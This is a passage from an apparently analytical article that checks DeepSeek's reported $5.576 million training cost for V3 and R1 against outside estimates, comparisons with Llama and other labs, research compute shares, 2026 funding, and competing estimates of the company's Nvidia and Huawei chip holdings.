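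Nvidia might have been expected to be faster, because the H100 exchanges data within a server at more than twice the H800's speed, and Nvidia's engineers forced tokens to spread evenly over the experts, which avoids delays at busy ones. They also used communication software that DeepSeek had published. But DeepSeek wrote its code for one model on one cluster, while Nvidia's has to work for many, and Nvidia's engineers say that their settings may not be the best possible. These reasons could explain a difference as small as 9%.

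The test makes it hard to argue that DeepSeek must have used several times the hours it reported. It also counts against Erdil's view that the reported hours were, if anything, high, since Nvidia's specialists, working more than a year later, needed slightly more. The test cannot show which chips DeepSeek used, because H100s and H800s would take nearly the same number of hours.

Press estimated the cost without using DeepSeek's GPU-hours or token count. Press applied general formulas for a language model's arithmetic to V3's dimensions and assumed 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb. For 671 billion parameters, that is 13.4 trillion tokens. The result was 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 2.5 million GPU-hours, and $2.9 million. The dollar figure is lower than DeepSeek's mainly because Press used the $1.14 hourly rate, which excludes running costs. Press called the agreement "remarkably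 good".

Some of that agreement is luck. Press assumed that DeepSeek did most of the training on texts of 32,000 tokens, but nearly all of it used texts of 4,000, so the estimate includes too much computing for attention. Press also counted a multiplication and an addition together as one operation, where the usual rule counts two. The first choice makes the total about 1.6 times too high and the second halves it, so they largely cancel. The hours also depend on an assumed speed of 300 trillion FLOP a second per chip, fairly close to the 343 trillion implied by DeepSeek's report. Press's estimate shows that V3 needed about as much computing as standard formulas predict, but Nvidia's measurement is much stronger evidence for the hours.

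### The number of tokens and the number of runs

Most of these checks rely on DeepSeek's own figure of 14.8 trillion tokens. Press's rule of thumb gives a similar number, but it only estimates how much text would have been sensible to use, and the published weights do not show how much DeepSeek used.

Some people suspected that the true total was larger because V3 performs so well for its training compute. Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute and does clearly worse on tests. Erdil attributes the difference to better methods, since V3 has many design improvements that Llama 3 70B lacks, and DeepSeek may also have had better data. Erdil also considers 14.8 trillion tokens normal for a model of this size. This explanation is reasonable, but confirming it would require retraining V3 on a known amount of text.

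However, DeepSeek would have had to understate its token count many times over to hide a far larger pre-training cost. Every extra trillion tokens adds 180,000 GPU-hours, or $360,000. If DeepSeek had used twice as much text as it reported, pre-training would have cost $10.7 million. For pre-training to cost $100 million, it would have needed about 278 trillion tokens, almost 19 times what it reported.

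The arithmetic also cannot show that DeepSeek trained V3 only once. If DeepSeek had run the whole cluster for a month, found a mistake and started again, it would have spent about $3 million more, and every calculation above would come out the same. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes the training as very stable, with no irrecoverable jumps in the model's error and no return to an earlier saved version. That description applies to the run that produced V3, not to any earlier attempts. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek tests each technique on small models, does minimal tuning at large scale, and then combines everything in a single full run. For example, it first tried 8-bit training on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. As DeepSeek stated, the $5.576 million excludes such experiments.

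Outsiders have to take DeepSeek's word for the token count and the single run, but anyone with enough Hopper chips can check the reported hours by measuring how fast V3 trains.

### Why R1 cost less than Erdil estimated

When DeepSeek released R1, it did not disclose the cost of the model's reinforcement learning, so Erdil estimated that too. In each step of this training, the model generates several answers to each question in a batch, so the cost depends mostly on the number and length of the answers.

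The first R1 paper did not give the number of answers, so Erdil used the settings from earlier DeepSeek work, which were 1,024 questions per step with 64 answers each. From charts in the paper, he estimated about 8,000 steps and an average answer of 4,000 tokens. That makes 2.1 trillion tokens. Erdil allowed eight FLOP per active parameter for each token, four to generate it and four for the backward pass. The total was about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or $1 million if the chips worked as efficiently as in V3's pre-training.

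This estimate covered only R1-Zero. R1 itself needed a second round of reinforcement learning, which might have doubled the cost. But Erdil thought there could easily have been half as many questions, and so settled on about $1 million in total.

In September 2025, DeepSeek disclosed a cost of $294,000 in *Nature*, including $202,000 for R1-Zero. The total is less than a third of Erdil's estimate. Neither the total nor Erdil's estimate includes V3, so the difference must come from the reinforcement learning.

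The revised *DeepSeek-R1* paper gives the settings that Erdil had to guess. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. That is 512 answers per step, where Erdil had assumed 65,536. In total, R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million answers, roughly a hundredth of Erdil's estimate.

With a hundredth as many answers, Erdil's method would put the cost of R1-Zero at about $10,000. DeepSeek reported $202,000, so each answer must have cost some 20 times more than Erdil thought. If answers averaged 4,000 tokens, each chip performed about 17 trillion FLOP a second, compared with 343 trillion in pre-training. The real average was probably higher, because DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens late in training and answers then became much longer. The drop in speed would then be smaller, but probably still large.

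Erdil had considered and rejected this possibility, because reinforcement learning would have cost as much as pre-training only if utilization had been five times worse, which Erdil thought unrealistic. A second check, based on DeepSeek's customer prices, gave between $600,000 and $2.2 million, but it used the same figure of 2 trillion tokens. Erdil's estimate came as close as it did because it assumed far too many answers and far too little time for each, and these errors offset each other.

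Reinforcement learning is slow because the model writes its answers one token at a time. For each token, the chip must fetch a lot of data from memory but does little arithmetic with it, so memory speed limits how fast the model can generate answers. Zhao and colleagues call the speed of generating answers a critical bottleneck in this kind of training. Epoch AI's study of research spending also assumes a lower utilization for reinforcement learning, 5% to 20%.

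Another test of R1-Zero's reported 198 hours is whether the model had time to write its answers. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and used each batch for 16 steps, so 10,400 steps needed 650 batches. Erdil gives R1's speed for ordinary users as about 50 tokens a second. At that speed, an answer takes 11 minutes to reach the earlier limit of 32,768 tokens and 22 minutes to reach the later one. Even if some answer in every batch reached the limit, the writing would take about 143 hours. That leaves 55 hours for scoring the answers and adjusting the model, so the reported time is at least possible.

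## What the figure leaves out and what it can be compared with

The $5.576 million is a believable price for renting the 2,048 chips used for two months in V3's final training run. It leaves out the additional computing and the people DeepSeek needed beforehand to find out which design and data worked.

### Costs outside DeepSeek's table

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a few of the excluded experiments in enough detail to estimate their cost. DeepSeek trained eight models to test two features of V3: a training method in which the model predicts two tokens ahead instead of one, and a new way of spreading the work evenly over the experts. Four of the models had 16 billion parameters and four had 229 billion, and half of the eight used the new feature being tested while half did not. By the usual rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token, the eight models needed about 3.6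 × 10²³ FLOP in total, or 11% of the compute for V3's pre-training. At the speed of the main run, that is 290,000 GPU-hours, or about $0.6 million.

Those eight models settled only two design choices. The tests of 8-bit training were additional, and DeepSeek had already worked out V3's attention method and type of experts on an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2. Lambert writes in Interconnects that developers normally train thousands of very small models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, so that they waste little time on large ones that fail. He guessed that the pre-training experiments for V3 took two to four times as much computing as DeepSeek reported for the model itself, which would cost $11 million to $22 million.

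Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much it spent on failed training runs. Amodei says AI companies sometimes use spare chips to train larger models that are not ready for release or that need more than one attempt.

DeepSeek also spent money producing synthetic data. To train V3 in mathematics, coding and logic, it first trained a specialist model for each field, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The specialists then generated training examples for V3, and DeepSeek kept the good ones. The 5,000 GPU-hours reported for V3's post-training are probably too few to include training the specialists.

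Other companies may have unintentionally paid for some of V3's data. Lambert mentions the suspicion that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms forbid competitors to do. This is hard to prove because text from ChatGPT is now so common on the web that any developer who collects web pages will pick some up.

The figure also leaves out staff pay. The V3 report lists 139 technical authors, and Lambert thought their pay could easily exceed $10 million a year. That would be only about $72,000 each, but it is more than the reported $5.576 million.

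DeepSeek priced its chips as if it had rented them, at $2 an hour. Charging V3 only for the 57 days it used the cluster is reasonable, since the chips are used for other work for years afterward. But a company that wants to own such a cluster has to pay for the chips upfront. At the $30,000 market price Lambert gives for an H100, 2,048 chips cost about $61 million, and they still need servers, networking and a building. At $2 an hour, it would take about 20 months of continuous use for the rent on a chip to cover its purchase price.

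### Final runs as a share of research compute

Few companies publish what they spend on research compute. In January 2026 two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to disclose it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those sums with the cost of the models the companies released. They did the work for Epoch AI, which had already made a similar estimate for OpenAI in 2024. For the two Chinese companies they proceeded as follows:

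1. They took each company's research compute spending over a year from its listing documents.
2. They listed the models the company released in a year that began one quarter later, because a company pays for the research some months before a model comes out.
3. They estimated the FLOP for each model's final run, including post-training, and converted it into H800 GPU-hours, assuming a range of likely utilization rates.
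4. They multiplied the hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.
5. Since nobody knows the true utilization or price, they ran the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from likely ranges.

The last column of the table applies each company's share to the $5.87 million that DeepSeek reported for V3 and R1 together.

| Company | Research compute spending | Period | Share spent on final runs | Research compute for V3 and R1 at that share |
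|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% | $61 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024 to June 2025 | 12.3% | $48 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | 22.6% | $26 million |

Final training runs accounted for less than a quarter of spending at all three companies, even though OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much as either of the others. If DeepSeek's share was similar, it spent roughly $26 million to $61 million on research compute for V3 and R1.

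This range is only an illustration. Each share covers all the models that a company released in a year, and DeepSeek released others besides V3 and R1, such as DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024. Using the shares properly would require adding up the final runs of every DeepSeek model from the same year. The result would be DeepSeek's research compute for that year, which would be higher than $26 million to $61 million.

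DeepSeek's own share is also unknown, and there are arguments for both a higher and a lower share than the other companies'. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the leaders can learn from them what works and skip many experiments, so final runs should take a larger share of its budget. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to decide. DeepSeek was behind the leading American companies in 2024, which suggests a high share. But it also had to pay to test the many methods it developed for V3, which would lower the share.

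MiniMax's 22.6%, which sets the lower end of the range, is particularly uncertain because it depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million. Without MiniMax's video models, the share falls to about 12%, and the lower end of the range for V3 and R1 rises to $48 million. The $48 million is probably too high, because Denain and Wu could exclude the video models from the final runs but not from the research spending. Z.ai's 12.3% is probably too high, because its documents give the fees it paid to outside computing providers but not the cost of its own research hardware.

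The study also measures spending rather than computation. Chips often sit idle between experiments or while engineers look for a mistake, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on final training.

A different method gives a similar estimate. Lambert guessed that V3's experiments cost two to four times as much as the reported figure for its final run. Adding the final run brings the total to between $17 million and $28 million, not counting synthetic data or DeepSeek's other projects. The computing behind V3 probably cost tens of millions of dollars.

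### DeepSeek's yearly costs

Lambert's figure of about $500 million is for running the whole company for a year. It has four main ingredients:

- **Number of chips.** Lambert quotes outside estimates that DeepSeek had computing power equal to 20,000 to 50,000 A100s.
- **Price of chips.** At $30,000 for each H100, Lambert thought the chips had probably cost over $1 billion.
- **Electricity and similar costs.** For a cluster of more than 10,000 chips, Lambert put these at over $10 million a year.
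- **Staff.** The 139 authors add at least another $10 million.

Chips make up nearly all of this estimate, so its accuracy depends on the chip count, and Lambert's numbers are not quite consistent. An H100 is about three times as fast as an A100, so computing power equal to 50,000 A100s is about 16,000 H100s, which would cost a little under $500 million, not $1 billion. If the chips last four years, that is about $120 million a year. Lambert also did not know whether DeepSeek owned or rented its chips, and warned of a large margin of error because of unfamiliarity with business costs in China. DeepSeek probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but $500 million could easily be two or three times too high.

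Amodei reached a similar view from a different count. He estimated that the 50,000 Hopper chips DeepSeek reportedly owned cost about $1 billion, and guessed that the major American AI companies had only two to three times as many. He concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from theirs.

### Comparisons that mix different kinds of cost

After R1 came out, many people compared DeepSeek's $6 million with the billions that American companies spend. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, roughly 900 times the cost of V3's final run. But that money paid for a year of experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models, all of which DeepSeek's figure leaves out. OpenAI's final runs that year cost about $500 million, around 85 times as much as V3 and R1 together. The $500 million covers several models, including GPT-4.5, so this still doesn't compare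 one model with another. Amodei also objected to the comparison, saying in his essay and again in an interview with ChinaTalk that DeepSeek had not built for $6 million something that cost others billions.

Sceptics made the reverse mistake when they compared the $6 million with the purchase price of all DeepSeek's servers, which SemiAnalysis put at $1.6 billion. Those servers will run for years and are also used for experiments and for answering users' questions. DeepSeek's figure, $5.576 million, is the rent for 2,048 chips for the 57 days of one training run, so the larger figure does not disprove it.

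A fair comparison uses the same kind of cost on both sides. For example, MiniMax and Z.ai spent about $32 million and $27 million on a year of final training runs, judging by Denain and Wu's shares. Amodei's rough figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also comparable because it is the training cost of a single model.

### V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B allows a more exact comparison. Meta released it on 23 July 2024, five months before V3, and published both its weights and its GPU-hours. Meta reports 30.84 million hours on H100s, 11 times V3's 2.788 million. When V3 appeared, the software developer Simon Willison pointed out the ratio and quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who said V3 used about 11 times less compute.

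GPU-hours and compute are different measures, but here the ratio is nearly the same for both. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the model's FLOP and token count.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama divided by V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 2.788 million (H800) | 30.84 million (H100) | 11.1 |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $5.6 million | $61.7 million | 11.1 |
| Parameters used for each token | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
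| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
| Pre-training FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.6 |
| Average FLOP per second per chip | 343 trillion | 342 trillion | 1.0 |

On average, DeepSeek and Meta got the same speed out of each chip. V3's 8-bit arithmetic could in theory have made DeepSeek's chips much faster, but communication between the experts cancelled out that advantage. DeepSeek saved money because V3 needs far less arithmetic. Almost all of that difference comes from the number of parameters used for each token, since V3 uses only some of its parameters while Llama, a "dense" model, uses all of them.

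Using 11 times less computing than Llama would mean little if V3 were a much worse model. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3's base model clearly beat Llama's on mathematics and code, for example scoring 61.6% against 49.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems. It also scored 64.4% against 52.8% on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. But such margins depend on how the test is run. Meta reports 61.6% on MMLU-Pro for the same Llama model when it reasons step by step before answering.

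Epoch AI, which has no stake in either model, combines many tests into a single index. Its *DeepSeek-V3* page lists a score of 132 for V3, and its *Llama 3.1-405B* page lists 128 for Meta's model. So V3 was at least as good overall, and probably a little better.

### Whether the usual progress explains the difference

The Llama comparison is a way to test Amodei's argument that V3's low cost was on trend, with costs falling about fourfold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured progress by placing models that had taken different tests on one common scale. They estimated that methods become about six times more efficient each year, which is higher than earlier estimates. For the five months between Llama 3.1 and V3, the two rates give:

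4^(5/12) ≈ 1.8

6^(5/12) ≈ 2.1

Ordinary progress over the five months between the two models should therefore have made V3 cost about half as much to train as Llama, but it cost one-eleventh as much. At these rates, an elevenfold saving takes 16 to 21 months. Something else has to account for the remaining factor of five or six.

Most of the gap between Meta's training costs and DeepSeek's probably comes from Meta's decision to build a dense model. Researchers had been using mixtures of experts in language models since 2017, and the Llama Team knew about them. It chose a dense design "to maximize training stability", accepting a higher cost to reduce the risk that training would go wrong. For similar reasons, it preferred a simple post-training method to more complex reinforcement learning. Meta used its computing budget efficiently within that design, since it calculated that 405 billion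 parameters was about the best size for the budget.

How much a mixture of experts saves is uncertain. Sanderson and colleagues also put V3's advantage over Llama at about 11 times, but warn that the models differ in too many ways for this to measure the value of any one method. They prefer about seven, from another group's experiment that compared a mixture of experts with a dense model doing the same arithmetic per token. If seven is right, ordinary progress easily covers the rest of V3's advantage. But they also cite an earlier DeepSeek model that matched a dense one from Meta with 40% of the computing, a saving of only 2.5 times. If that figure is right, a factor of about four remains, and ordinary progress explains only half of it. The two effects also overlap, because the yearly trend already includes companies switching to better designs such as this one.

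Training data may account for some of the rest. DeepSeek raised the share of mathematics and programming in V3's training text, and V3's largest leads over Llama are in those subjects. Llama does better on some tests of ordinary English. In DeepSeek's own figures, Llama scores 56.8% on an English reading test from Chinese school exams and V3 scores 51.3%. V3 used one-eleventh of Llama's computing, but it did not match Llama's reading comprehension on this test.

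There is also good evidence that Llama 3.1 405B was expensive for its quality, so it doesn't represent American AI in general well. Epoch AI gives the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released a month before Llama a score of 130, two points higher than Llama's. Anthropic trained it for a few tens of millions of dollars, which may well be less than the $62 million that Llama's GPU-hours would cost at DeepSeek's assumed rent.

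Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model, in April 2025. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* quotes Meta's figure of 2.38 million H100-hours for its pre-training, about 11% less than V3's, and Epoch AI gives the two models the same score. Meta had thus cut its GPU-hours thirteenfold in the little over eight months since Llama 3.1, while the usual trend would have cut them about threefold. Some of this saving may be due to DeepSeek, because Meta's engineers could by then read how it had trained V3. But since Meta made the saving so soon after changing its design, the elevenfold gap seems to have had more to do with Llama 3.1 than with any lasting Chinese lead.

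Epoch AI's index does not support Amodei's calculation on one point, which is that it counted V3 as worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet by a factor of two. V3 scores 132, between the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) and the improved version from October 2024 (133). If the models were equally good, the trend predicts that V3 would be three to four times cheaper. At a cost of $30 million for Sonnet, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper, somewhat better than the trend. Amodei relied partly on tests that Anthropic had not published, and he said Sonnet was far better at real programming work, which a general index may not capture. His wider point holds either way, because V3 was much closer to the expected price than the comparison with Llama suggests.

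### Outside funding in 2026

DeepSeek took no money from outside investors until 2026. In June of that year it closed its first funding round, which Li (2026), in *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise*, put at more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). According to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, founder Liang Wenfeng put in around 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion) of his own money, which helped him keep control of the company.

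DeepSeek raised about twice that amount four months later. Gonzalez (2026), in *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B*, reported that the company had increased its target twice and that analysts expected it to list its shares soon. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* put the total at nearly $16 billion and listed powerful state-backed institutions among the investors. The two rounds total about $23 billion.

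DeepSeek planned to spend the October funding on training models, computing infrastructure and hiring, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026), which relied on a Shanghai financial newspaper. Computing was the main priority, and earlier reports said that DeepSeek was building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia. An industry analyst believed that the models DeepSeek was training already had more than 2 trillion parameters, three times as many as V3. The analyst expected most leading Chinese models to reach 5 to 8 trillion in 2027, which would probably increase spending on computing several times over. DeepSeek did not comment.

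The funding does not cast doubt on the V3 figure. Investors' money has to last for years and pay for salaries and serving users as well as training, so dividing $23 billion by $5.576 million would again compare unlike things. But DeepSeek evidently does not expect to keep up with its competitors on a few million dollars per model. Amodei predicted this when he wrote that companies put their savings from better methods into larger models. The funding also suggests that Liang's situation has changed since July 2024, when he said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem.

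## How many chips DeepSeek held, and of which kinds

DeepSeek has never published a full inventory of its chips. Estimates of its stock of Hopper chips (the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20) in early 2025 range from a few thousand to 50,000. DeepSeek's papers describe particular clusters, which give a minimum. Higher figures come from outsiders or from leaked minutes of an investor meeting.

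### Chips that DeepSeek has disclosed

The oldest chips are the A100s that the hedge fund High-Flyer bought before the first export controls. According to 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), the fund's first supercomputer, Firefly I, had 1,100 GPUs and cost about 200 million yuan. Firefly II followed two years later with about 10,000 A100s, for 1 billion yuan (roughly $155 million at the time).

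In August 2024, DeepSeek's engineers reported in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* that the second machine had about 1,250 servers with eight A100s each (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024). They built it in 2021 with the plug-in version of the chip, and each server reached about 83% of the speed of Nvidia's standard A100 server at 60% of the price. Each server had a single network card, while Nvidia's had nine. That was enough for most models of 2021, but large language models need chips to exchange far more data, and DeepSeek later added direct links between chips. The engineers also reported a year of hardware-failure data from the cluster, so it was still in use not long before V3.

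A supplement to DeepSeek's *Nature* article on R1 first disclosed that the company had used A100s to prepare for R1. Reuters reported in September 2025, in a story carried by CTV News, that the supplement was also the first time DeepSeek had acknowledged owning A100s, but the company's engineers had written about all 10,000 of its A100s a year earlier.

DeepSeek has disclosed far fewer H800s. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a figure of 2,048 for V3, and Zhao and colleagues repeat that number. The 512 H800s that trained R1 may well have been part of the same cluster. According to the South China Morning Post, DeepSeek and High-Flyer had stockpiled H800s before the United States banned their export in 2023. Liang founded DeepSeek only three months before Nvidia had to stop selling H800s, so High-Flyer probably ordered most of the stock.

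In early 2025, DeepSeek published statistics on how it serves its users. Atlas Cloud reproduces the text, and Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reports the same totals. In the 24 hours from noon on 27 February, Beijing time, V3 and R1 together ran on an average of 226.75 servers and a maximum of 278. Each server had eight H800s, so the two models used 1,814 chips on average and 2,224 at the peak. At $2 per GPU-hour, the service cost about $87,000 a day, so 64 days of service cost as much as V3's final training run.

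The peak of 2,224 is the largest number of H800s that DeepSeek has documented, and it is only 176 more than V3 needed. It might be the company's whole stock, because DeepSeek wrote that it deployed its services "across all nodes" (servers) in the daytime and gave some of the servers back to research and training at night, when fewer people used the services.

If DeepSeek had only 278 servers, its research would have been limited to the difference between peak and average use for serving users, the equivalent of 410 H800s running around the clock. A company working on its next model is unlikely to accept that for long, although demand was unusually high in the weeks after R1. Either "all nodes" meant all the servers in a pool set aside for serving users, or DeepSeek did its research on other chips. It could have done some of it on the A100s.

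### Wang's 50,000 H100s

Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American data company Scale AI, made the best-known claim about DeepSeek's chips in a CNBC interview in January 2025. "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s," he said, adding that DeepSeek could not talk about them because they breached US export controls. Elon Musk replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview, according to Fortune (2025).

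Wang gave no evidence, and Fortune notes that he had described AI as a war that the United States must win. He may also have misunderstood someone else's estimate. Heise, a German technology news site, pointed out that analysts had estimated DeepSeek's Hopper chips at 50,000 in total, counting H100s, H800s and H20s. If Wang heard "50,000 Hoppers" and repeated it as "50,000 H100s", his claim is not separate evidence for the total. Amodei made this mistake in interviews and corrected it.

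### SemiAnalysis's 50,000 Hopper chips

Patel and colleagues published the most detailed outside estimate in SemiAnalysis on 31 January 2025. They believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, but warned that not all of these were H100s. They estimated that about 10,000 were H800s and about 10,000 were H100s, and said that DeepSeek had orders for "many more" H20s, which Nvidia could still sell to China.

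Heise lists the chips behind Patel and colleagues' cost calculation: 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and the 10,000 older A100s, a total of 60,000. Patel and colleagues say Nvidia had made over a million H20s in nine months, so DeepSeek's would be a small part of that output. DeepSeek could only have bought its H20s recently, since Epoch AI dates the start of H20 sales to February 2024, well after High-Flyer's other known purchases.

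Patel and colleagues write that DeepSeek shared these chips with High-Flyer, that the chips were spread over more than one location, and that they were used for trading and serving users as well as for research and training. So even if the total is right, DeepSeek could not have used 50,000 chips on one model.

The same analysts estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and another $944 million to run. Neither figure is annual. The $1.6 billion covers hardware bought from 2021 on, or about $27,000 per chip, including each chip's share of the server.

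The $944 million must also cover several years. If it covered only one, running each of the 60,000 chips would cost $1.80 an hour, nearly all of the $2 rent that DeepSeek assumed, and rent has to pay for the hardware too. Over four years, a common working life for a server, the running cost falls to $0.45 an hour. Buying and running the chips would then cost about $1.21 an hour per chip, which is believable for chips that rent at $2.

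Most of SemiAnalysis's method is not public. Patel and colleagues refer readers to their Accelerator Model, a separate SemiAnalysis product, for specifics, and part of the article is for subscribers only. The free part contains no purchase records and names no sellers. It mentions job advertisements in which DeepSeek boasted of access to tens of thousands of GPUs, but the 10,000 A100s and a few thousand H800s would already account for some of those.

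The analysts wrote that they were "confident" that spending on GPUs exceeded $500 million, but only that they "believe" the figure of 50,000 Hoppers. The spending figure alone implies undisclosed chips. The A100 cluster cost about $155 million, and 2,224 H800s at Lambert's price of $30,000 each would add $67 million, bringing the total to less than half of $500 million.

### Why the kind of chip matters

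Training depends mainly on arithmetic. An H800 is as fast at this as an H100, but an H20 has only about 15% of the H100's speed. If the 30,000 remaining Hoppers in SemiAnalysis's estimate were all H20s, they would add only as much arithmetic as 4,500 H100s:

10,000 + 10,000 + 0.15 × 30,000 = 24,500

SemiAnalysis's fleet is therefore about half as powerful for training as Wang's. It would still be large enough, in principle, for DeepSeek to have run about a dozen trainings the size of V3's at once, since V3's 2,048 chips are 8% of 24,500.

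The H20 does much better at serving users. As in R1's reinforcement learning, the speed of a chip's memory limits how fast a model can write answers, because for every token the chip has to read the active parameters and the stored record of the conversation. Nvidia gave the H20 more memory than the H100 and made it about a fifth faster (roughly 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35). The same 50,000 chips therefore count very differently for the two kinds of work:

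| Chip | Number in SemiAnalysis's estimate | Equal to this many H100s for training | Equal to this many H100s for serving, if memory is the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 | 36,000 |
| Total | 50,000 | 24,500 | 56,000 |

The last column is a best case for the H20, because a provider can process many users' tokens together. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it for all of them, so it does more arithmetic per byte read. With parameters stored as 8-bit numbers, and ignoring the stored conversations, an H20 reaches its arithmetic limit when about 37 tokens pass through the same expert at once, compared with about 295 for an H100. Beyond 37 tokens, the H20 gradually loses its advantage.

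DeepSeek processes its users' requests in large batches. Zhou, Kourabi and Patel (2025) found in *DeepSeek Debrief* that DeepSeek's own service made people wait many seconds for R1's first word and could handle less text at a time than most competitors' services. They attributed this to a choice to use as little computing power as possible to serve users and keep the rest for research. They did not give a new chip count.

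H20s can also help develop a reasoning model such as R1. *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) explains that reinforcement learning now consists mostly of generating answers. So 24,500 chips is a fair measure of the fleet for V3's pre-training, but too low for the work that turned V3 into R1.

DeepSeek's own statistics cast doubt on the claim that it had 30,000 H20s. Patel and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek served its models more efficiently thanks to the H20's better memory. Four weeks later, DeepSeek wrote that all its V3 and R1 services ran on H800s. If it had 30,000 H20s, it would have had good reason to use them to serve users and keep its H800s for training, since H800s are far better at training than H20s.

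Most of the H20s may still have been on order, which the analysts' wording allows. DeepSeek may also have preferred H800s because it processed so many requests together, or it may have used its H20s to generate training data. But there is no public sign that it was using tens of thousands of H20s in early 2025.

### Liang's figure of 2026

According to minutes that Zhang saw, Liang later told investors that DeepSeek had computing resources equal to about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, and that most of the hardware had arrived in the previous two months. DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes, but 李 and 温 (2026) report in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, an article for China's National Business Daily, that an institution that had invested in DeepSeek verified them and dated the meeting to May 2026.

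If more than half of the 20,000 arrived between March and May 2026, DeepSeek had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 Hopper chips before that. This is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's estimate that, more than a year earlier, DeepSeek already had 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, not counting any H20s.

| Date | Source | Estimate | Basis | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, August 2024 | 暗涌Waves; An and colleagues | About 10,000 A100s | Press report on High-Flyer; engineers' description of the cluster | High |
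| December 2024 | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | 2,048 H800s | DeepSeek's account of V3's training | Fairly high, as a minimum |
| January 2025 | Lambert | Computing power of 20,000 to 50,000 A100s (about 7,000 to 17,000 H100s) | Other people's estimates | Low |
| January 2025 | Wang, quoted by Fortune | About 50,000 H100s | Wang's "understanding" | Very low |
| 31 January 2025 | Patel and colleagues | About 50,000 Hoppers, including 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s | Industry research, mostly unpublished | Moderate for a fleet larger than DeepSeek disclosed; low for the exact numbers |
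| February 2025 | DeepSeek's statistics, reproduced by Atlas Cloud | 2,224 H800s in use at the peak | One day of DeepSeek's service | Fairly high, as a minimum |
| May 2026 | Liang, quoted by Zhang | Equal to about 20,000 H-series chips, mostly new | Leaked minutes | Moderate |

Liang's figure agrees better with what DeepSeek has disclosed. Three A100s do about as much arithmetic as one H100, and High-Flyer's PCIe version is somewhat slower, so the 10,000 A100s are equivalent to about 2,800 H100s. Adding the 2,224 H800s brings the total to about 5,000, so DeepSeek could also hold several thousand undisclosed Hoppers before the total reached 10,000.

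Liang's number may also be unreliable. He was asking investors for money to buy computing, so he had a motive to present DeepSeek as short of it. He may have counted only DeepSeek's own chips, while SemiAnalysis included those DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer. The term "H-series" could mean H100s or the much slower H20s.

Some of the new hardware may have come from Huawei rather than Nvidia. Cunningham writes that, according to the leaked transcript, DeepSeek had been allocated roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, which Liang considered equal to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. A Blackwell chip is somewhat more than twice as fast at arithmetic as an H100, so the Huawei chips would equal about 9,000 H100s, close to half of Liang's total if he included them. Cunningham finds Liang's ratio of four to one reasonable for serving users, but estimates that eight to ten Huawei chips are needed to match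 one of Nvidia's best when training a large model.

Liang's figure could include a few thousand H100s. US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of them, which Nvidia disputed. But the figure is too low to include 50,000 H100s, and it is consistent with SemiAnalysis's full 50,000 Hoppers only if High-Flyer controlled most of them or DeepSeek had lost access to them by 2026. DeepSeek's fleet in early 2025 therefore most likely had the training power of 5,000 to 10,000 H100s, well below SemiAnalysis's 24,500.

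A fleet of that size would have been enough to develop V3 and R1. Based on the share of compute spending that other companies devote to final runs, research compute for the two models would have cost $26 million to $61 million. At $2 an hour, that pays for 13 to 30 million GPU-hours, or about 1,500 to 3,500 Hopper chips running for a year. Even if DeepSeek had no H100s, its disclosed chips could have done that much work, with some capacity left for its other models.

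## Investigations into how DeepSeek got its earlier Nvidia chips

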